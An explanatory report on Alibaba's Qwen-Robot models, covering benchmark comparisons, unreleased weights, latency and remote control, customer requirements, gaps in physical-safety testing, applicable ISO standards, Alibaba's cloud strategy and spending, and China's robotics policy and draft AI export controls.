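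General-purpose language models can operate robots too, but their results are even harder to compare with Qwen-RobotManip's. A language model can be good at deciding what a robot should do next without being able to work out the joint movements. In research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, language models mostly failed when they drove a robot's joints themselves, but they could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the robot. Anthropic concludes that today's leading models can't control a humanoid without such a controller. A language model's success rate therefore depends partly on the software between it and the motors. The closest counterpart in Alibaba's system is the planner, Qwen3.6-Plus, rather than Qwen-RobotManip.

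Delay is another difference. *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models take a long time between commands because their reasoning is slow and the commands travel over the internet. A pause of several seconds may not matter while a robot chooses which room to search, but it does when a cup is slipping from its gripper.

Scores for π0.5, which many developers report, are not a reliable way to rank the systems indirectly, because the order of even two models can change with the robot and the test. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 and GR00T N1.6. The first three rows are from the Qwen-VLA paper and the last is from Nvidia's.

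| Test | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa-GR1, simulated humanoid | 37.0 | 49.9 |
| Simpler-WidowX, simulated arm | 46.9 | 63.2 |
| Trained tasks on a physical ALOHA | 71.6 | 28.6 |
| RoboLab, simulated Franka arm | 28.1 | 5.3 |

GR00T N1.6 was well ahead on the first two tests and far behind on the others. A company could accurately report either model as the stronger baseline, depending on which one test it used. A rival model's score can also depend on how carefully the company fine-tunes it.

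RoboArena avoids some of these problems. Anyone with the right type of Franka robot can run two models on a task of their choice without knowing which is which, then judge which did better. The models' ratings come from many such comparisons. On 30 May 2026, Nvidia's fine-tuned Cosmos3-Nano was first with 1,870 points, ahead of the Chinese model Spirit v1.6 with 1,785.

The lead of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 was based on only 20 comparisons, while Spirit v1.6 had taken part in 157. The 85-point gap was smaller than the 122-point standard deviation of Cosmos 3's rating, so the order could easily have changed with more comparisons. Qwen-RobotManip came out more than two weeks after that ranking. To take part, Alibaba would have to let outside testers run the model on their own robots, for instance over the internet, as it did for RoboChallenge.

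## Who can use the models, and what does it take to run them?

Alibaba has published a technical report on each Qwen-Robot model, but outside developers apparently can't download the models. In August 2026 the Qwen team had no plan to release the weights of Qwen-RobotManip or Qwen-RobotNav. Some Alibaba Cloud customers have tried the suite in pilots. A company that gets access still has to supply the robot, the controller and usually its own demonstrations. It also needs a safety system that works without the model, because the Qwen team has published few tests of physical safety.

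### What has Alibaba released?

Qwen's launch post on X, reproduced by traeai, links to a blog and the three technical reports. The reports on Qwen-RobotManip and Qwen-RobotNav also link to the code-sharing site GitHub. In notes dated 9 August 2026, the Fontaine blog, which follows an outside robotics project, described the Qwen-RobotManip page as documentation only, with no code or data. It also quoted a statement in the page's introduction that there was "currently no plan to release the model weights" for either model.

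| | Qwen-RobotManip | Qwen-RobotNav | Qwen-RobotWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Public since June 2026 | Public since June 2026 | Public since June 2026 |
| GitHub page | Documentation only | Linked in the report | Not linked in the report |
| Weights | No plan to release them (August) | No plan to release them (August) | Apparently not released |
| Sources of training data | Public robot data and human video, plus some proprietary image and text data | Mostly public building scans and driving data, plus generated data | Mostly public, plus an internal robot dataset |

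In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report*, however, the team writes "We therefore release both", meaning the plain version and the one that receives a record of recent behaviour. The GitHub statement is the better guide because it deals specifically with the weights and was still there two months later. It is unclear whether the team has changed its plans since August.

The Fontaine notes aren't fully reliable. For example, the Qwen team did test how performance changes with more data, contrary to the notes. But the statement about the weights is a direct quotation.

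The Qwen-RobotManip report has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY 4.0), so anyone may copy and adapt the text if they credit the team. That licence doesn't cover the model. The model hasn't been released, so there are no public terms on whether a company may use it commercially, alter it or build it into a product.

The word "open" in Alibaba's publicity is easy to misread as a claim that the models themselves are open. Alibaba Cloud stresses that Qwen-RobotManip learned manipulation from open-source datasets, but this refers only to the training data. Other laboratories can get most of the original recordings, but they would have to repeat the filtering and the conversion of human video. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* says the model "outperforms all open-source models" on two benchmarks, where "open-source" refers to the competing models.

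Searching for the model by name can also mislead. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-RobotManip* is available on Hugging Face, but it comes from a different developer.

Developers can still use the published methods. The Fontaine project planned to try three of the Qwen team's data filters on its own 229 hours of recordings, and to train models with and without the recordings they rejected. The Qwen team didn't report that comparison. Developers who need a working model right away can download π0.5 or Nvidia's GR00T N1.6 instead.

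### What is known about the customer pilots?

Very little has been reported about who is using the models. The South China Morning Post reported at launch that some cloud customers were already piloting the suite. Jungco also mentions pilots, and lists manufacturing, logistics, facilities, autonomous vehicles and service robotics as areas that AI for the physical world could affect, but the list doesn't show that a customer in each area is testing the models.

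Alibaba doesn't appear to have published the customers' names, their tasks or any results since June. The pilots therefore show that some companies were interested, but not that the models work in a business. Useful results would include how many hours the robots worked, how often a person had to step in and whether the robots damaged anything.

A customer doesn't need the weights to join a pilot. Alibaba could run the model on its own servers and control the customer's robot over the internet, as it did in RoboChallenge. The customer would depend on Alibaba's service and would have to send it images of the workplace.

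### Running an arm from a server

In the Qwen team's setup, Qwen-RobotManip runs on a remote server, which receives images from the robot and sends back movements over WiFi. To keep the arm from pausing while it waits, the server computes the next action chunk while the robot carries out the current one, a method called real-time chunking.

Suppose a chunk lasts one second and the server takes 0.3 seconds to answer, including network time. If the robot asked for a new chunk only after finishing the old one, it would stop for 0.3 seconds after every second of movement. With real-time chunking, it sends its images 0.3 seconds before the current chunk ends, so the next chunk arrives as the current one finishes.

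The motion is smooth, but it is still based on old images. In this example, the images are 0.3 seconds old for the first movement of the new chunk and 1.3 seconds old for the last. If someone moves the cup in the meantime, the arm will reach for where the cup used to be.

In describing this setup, the team doesn't give the actual delay for Qwen-RobotManip or explain what the arm does if the WiFi fails. The robot would still have the remaining movements in its current chunk, so the customer's software would have to control whether it finishes them, holds still or lets go of the object.

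### Running a mobile robot from a server or on board

The Qwen team measured the delay of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-RobotNav on a Unitree Go2 robot. A remote server took 196 milliseconds on average, including network delay. A Jetson Thor, an Nvidia computer small enough to fit on the robot, took 204 milliseconds.

The team reached that speed on board by using Nvidia's TensorRT software and storing each of the model's parameters in 8 bits. At that precision, 4 billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes, half as much as at the more usual 16 bits. Qwen-RobotWorld's 27 billion parameters would need about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits, plus memory for the video itself.

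A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 19.6 cm in 196 milliseconds and 20.4 cm in 204, an 8 mm difference that hardly matters. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* puts more weight on consistency, because the server's response time varied more than the onboard computer's and occasionally spiked. During a one-second spike, the robot would travel a metre without new directions. The team therefore considers the onboard computer more reliable for jobs such as following a person, while a server can run larger models.

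The robot can also take longer to react than the average suggests. If a person steps out just after the camera has taken an image, the model has to finish processing that image before it can process one that shows the person. With the onboard computer, new waypoints that account for the person could arrive about 0.41 seconds after the person appeared, when the robot has moved 41 cm. Braking at 2 metres per second squared would then take another 25 cm, for a total of 66 cm, even if the model detects the person in the first image that shows them.

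The same delay matters far more in a car. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 2.8 metres in 204 milliseconds.

A robot that loses its connection might not stop immediately. Eight waypoints can cover up to 2 metres indoors, so a robot that keeps following its last path could move for another two seconds. This helps during a brief network delay but is dangerous if someone has just stepped in front of the robot. The robot's own software needs to stop it after a set time without a connection.

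### What does the customer have to supply?

A company would need more than a robot and access to the model:

| | For an arm with Qwen-RobotManip | For a mobile robot with Qwen-RobotNav |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Demonstrations on its own robot | Possibly none |
| Cameras | Calibrated, if the model is to use camera-based movements | Ordinary colour cameras, preferably at a height and angle covered in training |
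| Control software | Moves the joints to the positions the model outputs | Turns waypoints into wheel or leg movements |
| Connection and computer | A server and a reliable network | A server, or a computer such as the Jetson Thor on board |
| Safety | Emergency stop, limits on speed and force | Emergency stop, obstacle sensors, a time limit on old waypoints |

The safety row follows from how the models work. It isn't a list that Alibaba has published.

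Recording demonstrations is probably the most work in preparing the model to control a robot arm. After fine-tuning on 22.9 hours of demonstrations, the model completed most of its attempts at trained tasks on the CobotMagic. On the ARX, after fine-tuning on only 130 demonstrations, it completed about a quarter of its attempts. If each demonstration took two minutes, including resetting the table, recording 130 would take a little over four hours. The robots and tasks differed, so these results don't measure how much each extra hour helps, but they suggest that an afternoon of recording may not be enough to make a robot reliable.

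The company would also need to fine-tune the model on its recordings. It can't do this itself without the weights, so Alibaba would have to do it or offer fine-tuning as a service.

Qwen-RobotNav has fewer requirements. It needs no depth sensor, and the team tested it on new benchmarks without fine-tuning it for each one. However, in most of its simulated training data, the camera was between 0.5 and 1.5 metres above the floor, with a horizontal field of view of 90 to 120 degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner with a camera 10 cm above the floor would be well outside that height range, so its maker would have to test whether the model still worked.

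### How much do the reports test physical safety?

The most relevant tests are of Qwen-RobotNav, and all took place in simulation. Some of the team's other results are easy to mistake for safety tests.

| Hazard | What the Qwen team measured | What those results leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A mobile robot hits a person or object | Collision rate of 5.7% to 6.4% when following a person | How hard a real robot would hit |
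| A walking robot falls | Falls in about 4% of attempts | How often a real robot falls, and onto what |
| A car crashes or leaves the road | At fault in a close encounter in 22% of scenarios, off the road in 27% to 34% | Driving a real car |
| An arm hits or crushes something | Completed tasks and stages | Force, speed and contact with people |
| A person gives a dangerous instruction | How well the models follow instructions | Whether the system refuses |
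| The connection fails | Average delay and how much it varies | What the robot does next |

The Qwen team notes that the larger version of Qwen-RobotNav had the lowest collision rate among "generalist models", at 5.7%. TrackVLA, a specialised model for following people, had a rate of 1.65% on the same test. A company that only needs a robot to follow someone through a crowd would have good reason to prefer TrackVLA.

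Success rates on R2R and RxR, the main route-following tests, don't measure safety, because a robot can bump into a table on the way and still succeed.

Retrying can also be a hazard. The Qwen team presents Qwen-RobotManip's repeated attempts after a failed grasp as a strength, and retrying usually does help with dropped objects. But if a drawer won't close because someone's fingers are in it, pushing again could injure them. A force limit enforced by the robot's controller would protect the person whether or not the model detected the fingers.

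The instruction-following tests also don't include requests that a robot should refuse. Qwen-RobotManip outputs a sequence of movements for any instruction it receives, so getting better at following instructions may also make it better at carrying out harmful ones. Other software, such as the planner, would have to check the request first.

The Qwen-RobotWorld team cites the "safety risks" of training robots in the real world as a reason to use a world model. But the team's tests check whether videos look physically plausible and don't measure how often the model correctly predicts an accident, so a generated video without a collision isn't reliable evidence that a movement is safe.

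### Which safety standards would apply?

Safety standards apply to the complete machine and how a company uses it, so the rules depend on the robot. ISO 10218 covers industrial arms and the work areas around them, ISO 13482 covers robots that assist people in daily life, and ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks in places such as warehouses. For cars, ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when the software misreads a scene, which is the more likely problem with an AI model.

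A common calculation shows why the emergency stop shouldn't depend on the model. It assumes that a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second until it stops. The mobile robot described above takes 0.41 seconds to react and 0.5 seconds to brake. In that time, the person could cover about 1.45 metres and the robot 0.66 metres, so the robot must start reacting when the person is at least 2.1 metres away. With a separate safety sensor that triggers the brakes within 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 1.3 metres. A certified sensor can also work without recognising what is in the way.

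ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark, is a closer fit for testing dangerous instructions than RoboChallenge and RoboArena, which score how well a robot does its task. ASIMOV tests whether a model recognises that a request or situation could lead to injury. It would suit the planner, Qwen3.6-Plus, better than Qwen-RobotManip, because a planner can answer in words and decline to pass the instruction on.

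## Why is Alibaba building robot models, and how does China's policy bear on it?

Alibaba's main commercial reason for building robot models is probably to sell more cloud computing, although it reports no separate revenue or spending for robotics. China's government has promoted embodied AI since 2025, and state-backed centres supplied some of the Qwen team's data and test facilities. China's planning agency has also warned that too many companies are making similar humanoid robots.

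### Who leads the robotics team?

Justin Lin (Lin Junyang), then Qwen's technology lead, announced the robotics group on X on 8 October 2025. Lin argued that models that handle images and text were turning into agents that use tools and memory over long tasks. Lin wrote that such agents "should definitely step from the virtual world to the physical world", as quoted in TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen chief reveals new robotics and embodied AI team* (2025).

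Lin left before the suite came out. Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026) reports that Lin stepped down on 4 March 2026 without giving a reason. Yu Bowen, who ran Qwen's post-training, resigned the same day, and Hui Binyuan, a researcher who worked on coding, had left in January. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, then told staff that Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, would continue to lead Tongyi Lab, according to EHangzhou's *Alibaba steps up focus on Qwen LLM* (2026). Wu also promised a new group to direct resources from across the company to large models.

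The robotics work continued through these changes. The Qwen team published Qwen-VLA in May and the suite in June, eight months after Lin's announcement. It is unclear who now runs the robotics group, since neither Caixin nor EHangzhou names a successor to Lin there. The closest named leader is Zhou, who as of March headed the lab that Alibaba credits with the suite. By August, Alibaba had moved its model labs into a new division, AI Labs and Applications, together with the Qwen app and its office software.

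Amap, the mapping business behind ABot-N0, is outside that division. Alibaba (2026) lists it under "All others" in its June-quarter accounts, with the health, film and games businesses. Amap's main product is an app for navigation, local services and ride-hailing, which about 370 million people used on 1 October 2026, according to 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%*.

The Qwen team treats ABot-N0 as a competitor. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* criticises it for keeping only a sliding window of recent images, which users can't adjust for different tasks. Alibaba's DAMO Academy also has its own world model, and Robbyant, which made LingBot-VA, belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. Alibaba doesn't appear to have explained how these teams divide the work, so one team's progress may not benefit Qwen-Robot.

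### How could robot models make money?

Alibaba could charge robot companies for using the models, but it could probably earn more by selling the cloud computing that goes with them. A customer might rent servers to fine-tune a model, store recordings, generate training videos or control robots. Alibaba is well placed to sell this. It had the largest share of China's AI cloud market in 2025, at 38.1%, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that Alibaba cites.

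Some robot companies already use Alibaba's cloud. 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, reports that Alibaba attributed higher sales of AI products to growing cloud use in industries such as embodied AI, internet services, cars, finance and biotechnology. Those sales reached RMB17.9 billion in the September quarter of 2026, out of RMB61.0 billion for the whole cloud and chip division. Alibaba didn't say how much came from robot companies, or whether any of them used Qwen-Robot.

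Robots are unlikely to add much to these totals soon, as a rough calculation shows. If each robot used one server chip for eight hours a day, 300 days a year, at an illustrative price of RMB10 per hour, it would bring in RMB24,000 a year. Ten thousand robots would bring in RMB240 million, or about 0.1% of the division's annualized September-quarter revenue. A million robots would bring in RMB24 billion, or about 10%. These figures would be lower if several robots could share a chip.

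Training may bring in money sooner than daily operation, but how much depends on the kind of model. Generating DreamGen's synthetic samples for one simulated benchmark took nearly 30 times as many chip-hours as training the largest version of Qwen-RobotNav, though on less powerful chips. Qwen-RobotWorld could therefore create more demand for computing than the other two models if customers found its videos useful as training data.

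Alibaba could earn more from each hour of computing by using its own chips. Its chip unit, T-Head, makes the Zhenwu M890, an AI processor for data centres. Alibaba says more than 650 outside customers, including autonomous-driving companies, use Zhenwu chips through its cloud. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) reports that the next version, the V900, should enter mass production in early 2027 with three times the M890's computing power, and that Qwen is training its next models on T-Head chips.

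That hasn't yet been shown for the robot models. The Qwen team trained Qwen-RobotNav on Nvidia chips and ran it on a robot's onboard Nvidia computer. A customer who did the same would pay Nvidia for the hardware, and Alibaba would lose the hourly income from a server.

This may be one reason Alibaba keeps the weights private, because a customer who can't download a model has to use Alibaba's service. Alibaba hasn't given that reason. The decision is unusual for Qwen. Wu told staff in March that the company would keep its open-source strategy, and in August it released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a language model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The robot models are far smaller, so size can't explain why their weights were withheld.

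Robotics doesn't look like a top priority for Alibaba so far. The suite came out in the June quarter, but when the company reviewed its recent models for investors in August, it listed language, coding, video, audio, image and music models and left out the robot models. 王's account of Alibaba's changing AI priorities in 2026 mentions the Qwen app, cloud services, office work and chips.

### How much is Alibaba spending?

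In February 2025, Alibaba pledged to spend more than RMB380 billion on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous decade. By November 2025, Wu thought the figure was "a bit conservative", in the words of Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. Alibaba reported then that it had spent about RMB120 billion on this infrastructure over the previous four quarters.

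Spending then rose quickly. The table shows Alibaba's total capital spending. Most of the recent growth went to AI infrastructure. The September figures come from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), which reproduces the company's results.

| Quarter | 2025 (RMB billion) | 2026 (RMB billion) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 38.7 | 67.7 | 75% |
| September | 31.5 | 50.5 | 60% |

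The two 2026 quarters total RMB118 billion, nearly as much as the four quarters Alibaba described a year earlier. The company attributes part of the increase to higher prices for chip components, so not all of it bought more computing power.

In November 2026, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets and overall investment plan because rules on computing were changing around the world. One target under review is 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to 王. Wu also cut the forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to 30–45%.

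The possible cut is to a long-term plan, and spending may not fall soon. 饶 reports that Wu expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. Alibaba's free cash flow was negative RMB34.5 billion in the September quarter, and the company doesn't expect it to turn positive until the second half of 2028. In August it raised HK$80 billion by selling new shares to help pay for its AI plans.

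None of these amounts is specific to robotics. Alibaba reports revenue and profit for four divisions, and robotics isn't one of them. The robotics team presumably belongs to AI Labs and Applications, which had revenue of RMB4.4 billion and an adjusted loss of RMB10.5 billion in the September quarter. That loss also covers Alibaba's language models and the cost of running the Qwen app, so it isn't a useful estimate of what the robot models cost.

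The split between divisions also makes it hard to judge whether robotics is profitable. The labs would pay to develop a robot model, while the cloud division would receive the income from customers who rent chips to run it. A cut in infrastructure spending might not stop the research, at least for models as cheap to train as Qwen-RobotNav.

### Which robot companies does Alibaba back?

Alibaba has invested in at least three Chinese robot companies. The sums in the table are the totals for each funding round, and Alibaba's own share isn't public.

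| Company | Date | Size of round | Alibaba's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree | June 2025 | About RMB700 million, according to Chinese media | One of several investors, along with Ant Group and Tencent |
| X Square Robot | September 2025 | US$140 million | Alibaba Cloud led the round |
| Dexmal | November 2025 | "Hundreds of millions of RMB" | Led the round, then joined a later one |

TechNode reported the X Square Robot figure. The Dexmal investment complicates Qwen-RobotManip's RoboChallenge result. Alibaba demonstrated Qwen-RobotNav on a Unitree Go2, but many laboratories buy that robot, so its use isn't evidence of a close partnership with Unitree.

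X Square Robot and Dexmal develop their own robot models, so Alibaba is backing companies that compete with Qwen-Robot. Investing in them makes sense if Alibaba's main aim is to sell computing. A start-up that trains a successful model on Alibaba Cloud earns Alibaba revenue even if that model is better than Alibaba's own, and Alibaba's stake in the start-up would also gain value. There is no evidence that any of the three start-ups has agreed to use Qwen-Robot.

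### What does China's policy actually provide?

Premier Li Qiang's government work report of March 2025 mentioned embodied AI for the first time. It listed the field as an industry of the future, alongside biomanufacturing, quantum technology and 6G, and called for a way to increase funding for such industries. The 2026 report included embodied AI again.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, go slightly further by calling for embodied AI to become a new source of economic growth, along with fields such as nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces. They show ministries, local governments and state-owned companies what kinds of projects the leadership wants, but they set no budget for embodied AI and no target for the number of robots.

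Shared facilities offer more practical help. In January 2025, a state-backed humanoid robot centre in Shanghai opened a training site with room for more than 100 robots, where people operate robots of different makes to record demonstrations. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 also called for national pilot bases, where companies can test AI applications that have left the laboratory but are not yet in commercial use.

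Qwen-Robot has benefited from this system in at least two ways. A national pilot base supplied the setting and equipment for testing Qwen-RobotNav on physical robots, according to the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report*. The government-supported Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center helped create RoboMIND, one of the public datasets that the Qwen team used.

This help made testing and data collection easier, but it isn't evidence that the government commissioned the models or paid for their training. Alibaba also had commercial reasons to enter the field, and its rivals in the United States and Europe have built similar models without China's policies.

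### Is the robot boom real demand?

Optimists point to China's heavy use of factory robots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total, and had more than 2 million in operation. Local suppliers can make motors, sensors and batteries cheaply, and developers can try their robots in nearby plants. Government purchases can also give manufacturers their first large orders, which help bring down costs.

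The installed arms are a much larger potential market for Qwen-RobotManip than humanoids. But most of them repeat fixed movements, such as welding the same joint on every car, and do so more reliably than any current VLA model could. Factories with jobs that change too often to program by hand are more likely customers. The model's 45% success rate in RoboChallenge is too low for most such work without a person nearby.

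In November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's planning agency, warned against a flood of very similar humanoid robots, which could leave less room for research. It said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries.

Shipment figures are consistent with both views. Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, which was rapid growth, and the largest suppliers were Chinese. But even if China's 150 makers had built all of them, they would have averaged fewer than 90 robots each. Several of the leaders shipped thousands, so most of the others must have shipped very few.

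A shipped robot also isn't necessarily doing useful work. In its 2026 prospectus, Unitree reported that research and education brought in nearly three quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Other buyers use humanoids as receptionists or rent them out for performances. These sales don't show that a factory would save money by using the robots.

Orders for robots also need to be interpreted carefully. In November 2025 UBTech, a humanoid-robot maker in Shenzhen, announced a RMB159 million order for a data-collection centre in Zigong, Sichuan, where the robots are meant to produce training data for other robots. The order will have helped to create a market if the resulting models work well, but otherwise demand of this kind could disappear when local governments stop paying for it.

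A crowded hardware market has some advantages for a company that sells models. Small manufacturers may be unable to afford their own AI research, and a model that works on many kinds of robot would spare them the expense. But Qwen-RobotManip would still need demonstrations and fine-tuning for each new robot. Many of these manufacturers may also fail, though Alibaba can limit its risk by charging them for computing as they use it.

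### Would the proposed export rules stop foreign use?

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for open-source exports.

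If the final list covers robot models, the consequences for Qwen-Robot would depend on how a foreign customer used it:

| Use outside China | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Applying methods from the published technical reports | Exempt, because the methods are already public |
| Sending images to a model on Alibaba's servers in China | Not covered |
| Installing the unreleased weights on a robot or a local server | Could need a licence |
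| Downloading the weights after a future open-source release | Simplified licensing for the release |

The exemption for public technology wouldn't cover the current weights, because Alibaba hasn't released them. Access over the internet would avoid the licence but add delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip between Hangzhou and a factory in Germany, about 9,000 kilometres away, takes at least 90 milliseconds, not including the model's computing time.

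Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

These controls are separate from the ones that worry Alibaba's investors. According to 饶, Wu attributed the lower forecast for cloud growth to uncertain supplies and new export rules on computing power. Those rules could limit the chips Alibaba can use to train and run its models, while the commerce ministry's draft would limit where it can send them.
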